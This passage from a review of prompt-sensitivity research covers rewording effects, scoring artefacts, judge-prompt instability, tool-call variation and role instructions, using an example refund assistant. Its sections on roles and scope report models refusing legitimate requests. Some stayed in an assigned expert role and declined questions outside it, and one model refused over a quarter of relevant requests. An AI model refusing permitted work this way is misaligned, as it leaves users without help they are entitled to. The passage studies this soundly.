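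Tasks without multiple-choice options produced some of the largest effects. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word manipulation cut the accuracy of Qwen 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words from the prompt into its programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, adding personas, emotional phrases or explanations lowered Qwen 32B from 65.1% to 53.7% on average. The same additions raised Llama 3.3 70B from 53.8% to 65.6%, so advice based on tests of one model would have been wrong for the other.

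### One hundred runs of every question

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of single runs. They put 198 very difficult science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt told the model to answer in a fixed sentence format, and a second prompt left that instruction out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

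Averaged over all the questions, politeness made almost no difference. The researchers compared the polite and commanding prompts on two models, using three standards for passing a question. Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, with GPT-4o mini scoring about six points higher with the polite prompt.

On some individual questions, however, the wording made a large difference. GPT-4o's share of correct answers to one question differed by 61 percentage points between the two prompts, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. These were the largest differences in each direction among 198 questions, and the researchers did not correct their significance tests for selecting them. But sampling noise is very unlikely to explain differences this large over 100 runs.

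This result supports the sceptics better than a large average effect would have. The wording affected performance on some questions a great deal, but Meincke and colleagues could find no reason why it helped on one and hurt on another, so a developer cannot use the effect. The shop's assistant will receive thousands of different requests, and if "please" helps with some and hurts with others, its average effect will be close to zero.

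The experiment also showed that a prompt's apparent effect depends on the standard for passing. Meincke and colleagues used three standards, which required the model to answer a question correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. They suggest the first for uses where no error is tolerable, the second where human-level error is acceptable, and the third where a system asks several times and takes the majority answer.

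With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 5 points above 25% by the strictest standard, 11 points above by the middle one and 22 by the majority one. The researchers chose 25% because each question has four options, and they conclude that by the strictest standard the model did not significantly outperform guessing. That comparison understates the model's performance. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row, so the benchmark for the strictest standard should be close to zero.

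Their finding about the format instruction does not depend on that comparison. Removing the instruction cut the pass rate by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini under the strictest standard, but made no significant difference to either model under the majority standard. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent, or their answers easier to read automatically, without helping them answer more questions correctly. Meincke and colleagues caution that constraining answers may hurt performance in other settings, as earlier research suggested.

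The standard would also matter for the kettle prompt, where rewording lowered the probability of REFUND from 0.55 to 0.45. By the majority standard, the case would usually pass with the first wording and fail with the second, so a tester would report that the wording changed the result. By the 90% standard, it would fail with both, and the tester would report no difference. For a shop that runs the model once per customer, the majority standard would also hide how often the better wording still gives a wrong decision.

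### Medical questions

Unstable answers matter more when someone's treatment depends on them. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested two general models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and three models adapted to medical or biological text. Each condition used about 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions. One kind of change replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and the other rephrased or reordered the sentences.

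| Valid responses (%) | Original wording | Synonyms | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.23 | 96.12 | 94.20 |
| Llama 3 | 99.43 | 96.23 | 94.81 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.04 | 96.28 | 93.23 |
| BioLlama3 | 99.12 | 96.10 | 93.30 |
| BioBERT | 98.11 | 95.67 | 93.43 |

Every model did worse after both changes, and medical training did not clearly protect against this. The models also followed formatting instructions less often, and BioBERT fell the most, from 97.5% to 90.1%. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the sentence structure of the description changed, the model chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) instead. Alkaeed concludes that such unpredictability is unacceptable in medicine.

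The example would worry any doctor, but the table is weak evidence that such errors are common. It gives the share of responses that were valid, and Alkaeed notes that a valid response may not be clinically correct, so a five-point fall does not show how many diagnoses changed. The models are also old, and some of the substitutions are doubtful. One replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to a patient's body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

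*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 23 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of its benchmarks, AMEGA, has 135 open-ended questions about 20 clinical cases, and a model judge awards up to 50 points per case for following medical guidelines. Substituting synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points (2.5% of the maximum), and changing sentence structure lowered it by 0.54 points (about 1%). These losses are small, but an average cannot show whether a model left out a minor detail or a step that the patient's safety depended on.

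On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered the same models' scores by 7.7 points, while changes in structure lowered them by only 1.6. At least part of the larger drop comes from lost information. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The new option no longer gives the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory by name might hesitate too, and the change fails the test for a wording variant.

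Structural changes did more harm than synonyms in Alkaeed's results, but synonyms did more harm in those of Kostić and colleagues. Model rankings were also much steadier in the second study than in the earlier work. On MMLU, nearly all of the 23 models scored lower after the synonym changes, but their order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On the clinical cases, the correlation was 0.89.

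### Fixed prompts and other people's words

Even if the sceptics are right that nobody can predict which wording will work, a developer can still try several wordings, keep the best one and never change it. Sclar and colleagues want researchers who compare models to report results for a range of layouts, but they consider it valid for someone building a product to choose a single layout that works well enough.

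Mizrahi and colleagues make a similar distinction by scoring each model on its accuracy with the best instruction and its average accuracy across all instructions. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B both reached 74% with their best instructions but averaged only 17% and 15%. The best-instruction accuracy is the relevant figure for a developer who writes the instruction once and reuses it, provided that the instruction does equally well on held-out cases, which played no part in choosing it. The average is closer to what users will get from a chatbot if they write their own instructions.

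The shop is in both positions. It controls its system prompt and can test it, but its customers write their own messages, with their own typing errors and ways of describing a leak. Changing the system prompt won't make those messages uniform. The provider will also eventually replace the model the shop uses, and there is no particular reason to expect that a wording chosen because it happened to suit the old model will suit the new one.

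One result in Mizrahi and colleagues' data counts against the idea that good wording is pure luck. With four OpenAI models, the benchmark creators' instructions beat the estimated average of GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. If all wordings were equally promising, that figure should have been closer to half. The creators may have written clearer instructions than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the original instructions may also have been in the models' training data, and if that explains the advantage, a developer writing a new prompt could not count on it.

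## The case that much reported sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies comes from scoring rules that mark correct answers as wrong. If they are right, part of the brittleness that sceptics cite comes from faulty tests.

### How scoring rules misread correct answers

For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Hua and colleagues used a common scoring rule that measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only "years" matches, and the answer scores 0.5 out of 1. Rewording the prompt so that the model writes "50" would double the score without improving the answer.

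Extraction rules can also fail on punctuation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a rule for scoring mathematics questions in several languages. The rule takes the last number after a fixed phrase and treats a full stop as a decimal point. German writers use the full stop to separate thousands, so the rule would read "1.200", meaning twelve hundred, as 1.2.

Many testers score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. They count the most probable letter as the model's choice, without reading the written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this made sense for older models, which followed instructions so poorly that their text was often uninterpretable. But a modern chat model may begin its reply with some other word. One prompt that Hua and colleagues tested asks for an answer in the form "I have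 chosen option [choice]". Suppose the right answer is C and the model is about to write "I have chosen option C". Nearly all the probability for the first token is on "I". The letters share the rest, perhaps 0.0004 for A and 0.0003 for C (the numbers are invented), so the tester records A and marks the model wrong. With a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the same model might put 0.95 on C and be marked right, even though its written answer is C in both cases.

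*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring heavily misrepresented the answers instruction-trained models wrote and was more sensitive to prompt format than those answers were. This casts some doubt on the best-known evidence for brittleness, since Sclar and colleagues' 76-point spread came from answer probabilities and Mizrahi and colleagues often required an exact match.

### Twelve prompts scored two ways

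Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks covering multiple-choice science, stories, mathematics and short factual questions, with twelve prompt templates (the fixed text around a question) for each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models by the probability they gave each answer option. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the written answers of all seven models, giving it the question and the correct answer and asking only whether the two answers matched.

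The most striking result came from Gemma 2, an open Google model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under option-probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Since the model wrote the right answer about 90% of the time under every template, the low scores must have come from the scoring method.

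The models' rankings also became more consistent, although the headline figures overstate the improvement. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the order was always the same.

| Benchmark | Option probability, four open models | Model judge, same four models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
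| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, agreement appears to rise from 0.15 to 0.90. But the 0.90 includes three commercial models that the 0.15 leaves out. For the same four models, it rises only to 0.50. The formula for the correlation shows why extra models matter so much. For n models, let d be the difference between a model's ranks under two templates:

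ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four models finish in exactly the opposite order under a second template. Their ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is −1, the lowest possible value. Now add three stronger models that take the same top three places both times. Σd² is still 20, but n is 7, so ρ rises to 0.64 even though the four weaker models still reverse their order. A developer choosing between two similar models should therefore look at the 0.50, which still allows considerable reordering. The small models may score so close together on GPQA that a few answers decide their order.

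A better scoring rule can also work. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a rule that simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The rankings agreed at 0.96 whether this rule or a model judge scored the answers. But this was an easy test of wording, because the twelve MATH templates differ mainly in their worked examples and in headings such as "Problem" and "Solution".

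Scoring also exaggerated the sensitivity of older models. With the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, replacing the rule with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to under 2 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. So the improvement can't come only from newer models being steadier. The 76-point spread may still be real, because it came from a different Llama 2 model with different tasks and prompts, and nobody has rescored those answers.

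### How large the misreadings can be

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured scoring errors across 36 open models and 15 tasks. Every prompt asked the model to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. The study compared the scores from a typical extraction rule with the verdicts of a large model judge, which matched human graders 97.5% of the time. It separated cases where the rule failed to find an answer in the text from cases where it found a correct answer but marked it wrong.

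| Model and task | Error in measured accuracy (points) | From not finding the answer | From not recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |

Llama 3 70B ignored the requested format in more than 60% of its mathematics answers. Gemma 3 27B followed it almost perfectly on the passages, but Gemma models often wrote more than the reference answer contained. Scoring errors moved Qwen3 32B down about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of 36 models. The study shows that scoring can be badly wrong, but it used only one prompt per task, so it can't show whether the error changes with the prompt.

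*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) shows that scoring errors can make models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. A simple rule for extracting answers failed on 19.5% of outputs when the prompt contained no examples and on 76% when it contained five, because the examples changed how the models wrote their answers. For Llama 3.3 70B with five examples, the scoring error was about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the real decline in performance was about 0.27. The rule would have ranked the model last in the study, although it was the best model without examples. The result supports Hua and colleagues about the size of scoring errors, but better scoring would not have removed the real decline, which was also large.

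Some format errors are real failures. A customer can understand "Decision: full refund", but if the shop's payment software looks for the exact word REFUND, the customer doesn't get the money. A strict rule would correctly record a failure, while a lenient judge would report that the prompt works. A developer needs both kinds of score in that case, because a wrong decision and one the software can't read need different fixes.

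### Flips behind stable averages

Individual answers can change between right and wrong even when the average score is steady. To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The answers came from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1 mini on the others. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the templates. The other 27% changed at least once, and on GPQA 48% did. Hua and colleagues still take the 73% figure as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

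Both descriptions can be true. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy varied by only half a point, yet 7 of the 50 sampled questions (14%) flipped at least once. The gains and losses largely cancelled out.

People graded these answers, so a rigid scoring rule cannot explain the flips. Unclear answers may explain a few, particularly on NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed with one another. Chance may explain others, since the study used temperature 0 instead of repeated runs. The percentages also depend on the number of templates. A question counts as unstable whether it fails under one of the twelve templates or six, so two templates picked at random would disagree on far fewer than 27% of the questions.

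Later studies found the same pattern. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the prompts had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. The paper calls this disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case must yield the same diagnosis. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added irrelevant statements to logic puzzles, which is a bigger change than paraphrasing, but the gains and losses again nearly cancelled out. With GPT-5 mini, 14.8% of the answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points.

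Changes that cancel out may not matter much to someone comparing models on a leaderboard. They matter to the shop, because wrongly giving one customer a refund after a prompt edit doesn't make up for wrongly refusing another.

### What the twelve templates varied

The result also depends on what Hua and colleagues changed. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which altered the instructions and the answer format but not the question. Some are quite inventive, such as a NarrativeQA template that introduces the story as a fragment from the "Galactic Chronicles" and another that introduces it as a gritty tale from the backstreets. None contains typos or rewords the facts the model has to reason about.

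Other kinds of variant can do more harm. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions themselves, the effect was mild for most models but not for GPT-5. In the logic study, reordering the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the statements without changing the answer lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2.

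Hua and colleagues' evidence therefore applies best to the part of a prompt that a developer writes. It gives the shop some reason to think that tidying up its instructions won't change average accuracy much. It provides little evidence about how accuracy changes when customers describe the same leaking kettle in different words.

### Rewording the judge

A model judge also follows a prompt, so it may be sensitive to wording too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) raise this objection against Hua and colleagues, asking how much sensitivity the judge itself has if it removes the sensitivity from a benchmark.

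They tested 25 judges from eight developers on 880 items. Each item came with two instructions that meant the same, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both asking for YES or NO. The judge answered each version twice, which made it possible to subtract its ordinary inconsistency:

cost of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of one wording

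A Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters gave a summary the same coherence rating every time when the prompt was identical, but only 66.8% of the time when the prompt was reworded.

| What the judge decided | Possible answers | Average cost of rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Whether a statement is true | YES or NO | −5.7 |
| Which of two responses is better | A or B | −4.5 |
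| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | −3.4 |

Judges from the same company tend to behave alike. After Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, only the first two effects were clearly larger than 2 points, their threshold for a difference that matters in practice. Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, on which a judge can switch between neighbouring ratings. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the effect shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. The averages also leave out judges that often gave different answers to identical prompts, because subtracting a lot of noise can make an unreliable judge look insensitive to wording. None of the judges were OpenAI models.

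Bellibatlu and colleagues had withdrawn an earlier version of this benchmark, partly because it had its own scoring artefact. One prompt asked whether a response contained errors, so NO meant the response was accurate, while in the other prompts YES meant it was accurate. A judge that answered both kinds correctly therefore appeared inconsistent. The apparent inconsistency was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test.

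Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found larger effects. They gave five judge models five wordings of each evaluation prompt, across 12 datasets. Their main measure of agreement is 1 when the verdicts are identical and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave an agreement of 0.89. Rewording it gave averages between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on what the judge had to assess. Human annotators using the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

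Rewording the judge's prompt sometimes changed which model came first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to fourth. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was only 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But the order never changed on a set of everyday dialogues. Each ranking used 100 samples, so a few verdicts could change the order of models with close scores.

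Yet agreement with people barely moved. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 above the default wording's. Two judges can make different mistakes and still match human ratings equally well on average, especially when the match is loose. Here the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.49. A developer who validates a judge only by its correlation with people could therefore miss the instability. (The SQuAD ranking was not part of this comparison, so the two results come partly from different tasks.)

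A much smaller test also supports this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges 20 times on each of ten questions with two wordings. One judge picked the same response most often under both wordings on eight of the ten questions, and the other did so on seven.

This problem probably affects Hua and colleagues' results less. Their judge had an easier job than most of these, because it saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. The judges in *JudgeSense* saw no correct answer, and the judge that scored SQuAD saw one but had to rate answers from 1 to 5. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's prompt the same while they changed the models' prompts, so rewording the judge's prompt might raise or lower all the scores without making accuracy vary more between templates. Their human graders largely agreed with the judge, with a chance-corrected agreement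 of 0.92 overall. Agreement was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, so the stability of results on that benchmark is less certain.

Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge and got almost identical results, but they never tested the effect of rewording the judge's instructions. Until someone does that for a judge that only checks whether an answer matches the known solution, the fairest conclusion is that their method is trustworthy for short answers with a known solution and much less so for ratings of quality.

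Another option is a scorer that has no instructions to reword. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier that takes a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and classifies the model's answer as correct or incorrect. It agreed with their large judge on 98.5% of the answers to the MMLU test, compared with 88.1% for the extraction rule. On questions about passages, it agreed with the judge on roughly 88% to 91% of answers.

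### When the wording changes what the model does

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, varied both the wording of the instructions and the method of reading answers in one experiment. They gave six open models questions about molecules, graphs (networks of connected points), music, tables and mathematics, using five wordings. For each pair of models, they calculated the accuracy difference under every wording, then the spread, which is the largest difference minus the smallest. If one model leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 5 under another, the spread is 15 points, or 0.15.

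In one condition they read the most probable option letter from the first token. In another they added "ANSWER:" after the prompt and read the letter there. Adding "ANSWER:" cut the median spread on the graph questions from 0.25 to 0.05, much as Hua and colleagues would predict, but changed almost nothing on the molecule and music questions. Depending on which questions a tester tried, they could have concluded that scoring explains nearly all prompt sensitivity or none of it.

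The models could also call tools in plain text, and the wording affected whether they did so. One question was how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule contains. Under four wordings, Qwen3 8B called the atom-counting program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms in prose instead and got the answer wrong. When the prompt included the program's result, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

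This happened often enough to affect the comparisons. On the molecule questions, the median spread was 0.17 when the models decided whether to call a tool and 0.02 when the prompt supplied the results. The link between calls and accuracy is simple. If c is the share of questions on which a model calls a tool, then:

accuracy = accuracy without a call + c × (accuracy with a call − accuracy without a call)

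Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool and 45% of the time when it doesn't. If a rewording lowers the call rate, c, from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy drops from about 95% to 74%. These numbers are invented, but on the molecule questions the models were right at least 97% of the time when they made a call. The real changes in c could be larger. On the graph questions, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool nearly every time under one wording and less than a third of the time under another. Most of that difference came from a clause asking for only the answer. Without the clause, the gap between the highest and lowest call rates fell from 69 points to 9.

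When three of the models answered the molecule questions again using their built-in format for tool requests instead of plain text, they called a tool every time under every wording, and the extra spread disappeared. In tables and mathematics, where the tools returned only intermediate results, some sensitivity remained even with the built-in format. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so commercial models may well call tools more consistently.

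The shop's assistant has the same weak point, because it has to look up the order to learn when the kettle arrived. If someone edits the system prompt to ask for only the decision, the model may skip the lookup and guess, and better scoring won't make that answer reliable. The shop could remove the risk by having its own software look up any order number in a customer's message and put the result in the prompt.

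## Whether role instructions improve answers

The kitchenware shop's system prompt opens with "You are the returns assistant for an online kitchenware shop." This is a role instruction, a line that tells the model who to be. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that by June 2023 a popular Reddit guide was recommending "Act as a" followed by a role. The paper also reviews 21 research papers that used roles to improve a model's performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models. Some did not compare prompts with and without a role, so they could not show that the role helped.

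People recommend roles to make answers more accurate, to change their tone and focus, or to define what the assistant should and shouldn't handle. A role could do any of these without doing the others, so each effect needs its own evidence.

### Accuracy

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. The roles were 112 occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother and boss. Some prompts told the model "You are a lawyer" and others "You are talking to a lawyer", while the control prompt contained only the question. Across open models from four families, no role did significantly better than the control, and a few lowered accuracy.

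Guides often advise matching the role to the subject. Zheng and colleagues found that matched roles beat unmatched ones by only 0.4 percentage points, or four more correct answers per thousand. Because the comparison was with unmatched roles, it doesn't show that a model told to act as a lawyer answers legal questions better than a model with no role.

One result looks more hopeful. When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, accuracy rose significantly. But they had 162 chances per question. A model that guessed afresh among four options each time would almost certainly be right at least once:

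1 − 0.75¹⁶² ≈ 1

A developer would have to know the best role in advance to benefit from a role instruction. Most of the researchers' methods for predicting it, including trained classifiers, did little better than picking a role at random.

#### The fourth Prompting Science Report

Researchers at the Wharton School tested roles on harder questions in the fourth of their Prompting Science Reports, the series that began with the hundred-run experiment on politeness. They gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions in one test and 300 similarly hard ones in another, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. The questions covered science, engineering and law.

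| Role | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert in the question's subject | No consistent gain, and in most cases no better than having no role |
| Expert in a different subject | Sometimes lower |
| Layperson or child | Often lower; "toddler" reduced accuracy in four of the six models |

The magazine reports small gains for particular models as exceptions, but gives no figures. The evidence shows that an expert role does not reliably help, but not how large a gain a developer might miss by leaving it out.

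The difference between the expert and toddler roles makes sense because a model can follow an instruction to answer like a toddler by giving worse answers. An instruction to answer like a physicist doesn't give the model physics knowledge it lacks, and if the model already tries to answer correctly, it has little to change in response.

Some models given the wrong expertise declined to answer because the question lay outside their assigned field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A refusal earns no marks, so part of the lost accuracy may have come from models staying in role rather than from worse reasoning. Similarly, if a developer adds "You are an expert in kitchen appliances" to improve answers, the assistant could refuse to answer a question about a late parcel.

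#### Evidence of gains and losses

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reached a somewhat more favourable conclusion from nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used three measures, two of which are differences in accuracy:

expertise advantage = accuracy with an expert role − accuracy with no role

robustness = the lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant detail − accuracy with no role)

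The expertise advantage was positive or not significant on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert role. These figures count no effect as a success because the researchers' standard was that an expert role should do no harm, so a model that ignored every role would score 100%. Llama 3.1 70B showed the clearest gains, improving on 37% of tasks when each question had its own moderately specialised expert, such as one in ancient history. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks with very narrow experts, twice as many as it improved on.

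The irrelevant details were names and favourite colours, and the worst of them lowered scores by almost 30 points. Because the robustness measure uses the worst result from a group, it would usually be slightly negative even if these details had no effect. But chance can't explain a 30-point drop on tasks with at least 200 questions. Scoring errors might explain some of it, since software extracted the answers by matching fixed patterns. Either way, a developer has no reason to add an irrelevant detail like a favourite colour to the returns assistant's prompt.

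The third measure, fidelity, was whether accuracy rose with the role's education, specialisation and closeness to the subject. It sometimes did, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that a short expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest as a possible explanation that a role shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They tested open models, including several small ones, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current commercial models.

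### Depth, clarity and format

Factual tests cannot show whether a role improves advice or a piece of writing. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 expert roles, including cardiologist, economist and software architect. GPT-4o mini answered each question in four ways:

- with no role;
- with a generic line such as "You are an expert economist";
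- with a longer role description that software chose because it most resembled the question;
- with a role description that Gemini Flash chose from a shortlist made by the same software.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced each one. The table leaves out the roles that software alone chose, which had the lowest average score.

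| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Role chosen by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.91 |

With the role Gemini chose, depth rose by 0.29 and clarity fell by 0.35. The six changes add up to almost exactly zero, so someone looking only at the average would conclude that the role had no effect.

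The role descriptions deliberately encouraged specialist framing and professional terminology, so it is unsurprising that the answers became deeper and harder to read. The generic line is a cleaner test of a role by itself. It had similar but smaller effects, raising depth by 0.19 and lowering clarity by 0.18 while leaving accuracy unchanged. The chosen roles also made answers longer, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may favour length or professional vocabulary, so part of the measured gain in depth may come from answers sounding more expert.

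Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the question. For requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the average was 4.40 with the role Gemini chose and 4.38 without a role. For requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates reduces inflation, it was 4.32 with the role and 4.44 without. The role raised the average in medicine and psychology and lowered it in finance, law, science and technology. The shop's customers mostly want a decision and a short reason for it, so clarity probably matters more to them than depth.

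#### Newer models and explicit instructions

GPT-4o mini is an old model, but Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models, most of them much newer. They took requests from real conversations in which the user had assigned a role, then made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions contained the same rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. The table shows how adding the role changed the results for five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

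| Model | Expert depth | Completeness of the procedure | Following explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

One request was for a method of predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to address the shortage of septic patients in the data and to warn that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The role evidently gave the model some information about the kind of answer the user wanted.

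The drop in rule-following is the most worrying result, because it appeared in all eight models and did not depend on a model judge. Longer answers don't explain it, since adjusting for length hardly changed it. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer structure. The shop needs both its limit of two or three sentences and its final "Decision:" line, but the limit may be at greater risk.

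Ji and colleagues also report that roles led models to add more unsupported details, such as invented statistics. The evidence for this is weaker because the changes were small, GPT-5.4 added slightly fewer such details, and the overall effect disappeared after adjusting for length.

These results come from roles in users' messages, often in conversations of three to five turns that another model helped simulate. After the first turn the two conversations could diverge, so the comparison no longer isolated the effect of the role. The shop puts its role in the system prompt, and Hu and colleagues found that placement matters for some models. The size of the drop may be different there, but the reported drop is large enough to justify checking.

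Hu and colleagues also tested open-ended tasks. Expert roles improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. In one example, an email asking a supervisor for feedback scored 7 out of 10 without a role and 9 with a writing role. The better email had a subject line and listed three points for comment. Asking for those features directly is more dependable than hoping that the model associates them with professional writers.

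### Scope

A role can also define which requests the model should handle. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants for specific purposes, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each system prompt gave a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, a reply for out-of-scope requests, and examples. The researchers then asked 3,351 plainly unrelated factual questions, which the assistants should have refused.

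| Model | Unrelated questions refused (English) | Relevant questions accepted (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 73.1% |

A detailed statement of scope can work, but how well depends on the model. Qwen3 235B kept almost perfectly to its scope on these questions, while Llama 3.1 8B answered most of the questions it should have refused. Mistral 24B refused nearly all of them, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests.

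The experiment doesn't show how much the role sentence contributed, because every assistant also had the lists, the examples and the prepared reply. The refusals in the Wharton experiment suggest that a role alone can narrow the scope, but that the limits then depend on how the model interprets the role, so a developer who cares about the limits should state them in the prompt.

### How far the vendors' advice conflicts with the experiments

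Anthropic recommends putting a role in the system prompt because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and says that even one sentence makes a difference. Its example is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The studies of factual accuracy did not test effects on behaviour and tone. Ji and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are evidence against expecting a role to also make answers deeper or more complete, although they put the roles in the user's message rather than the system prompt.

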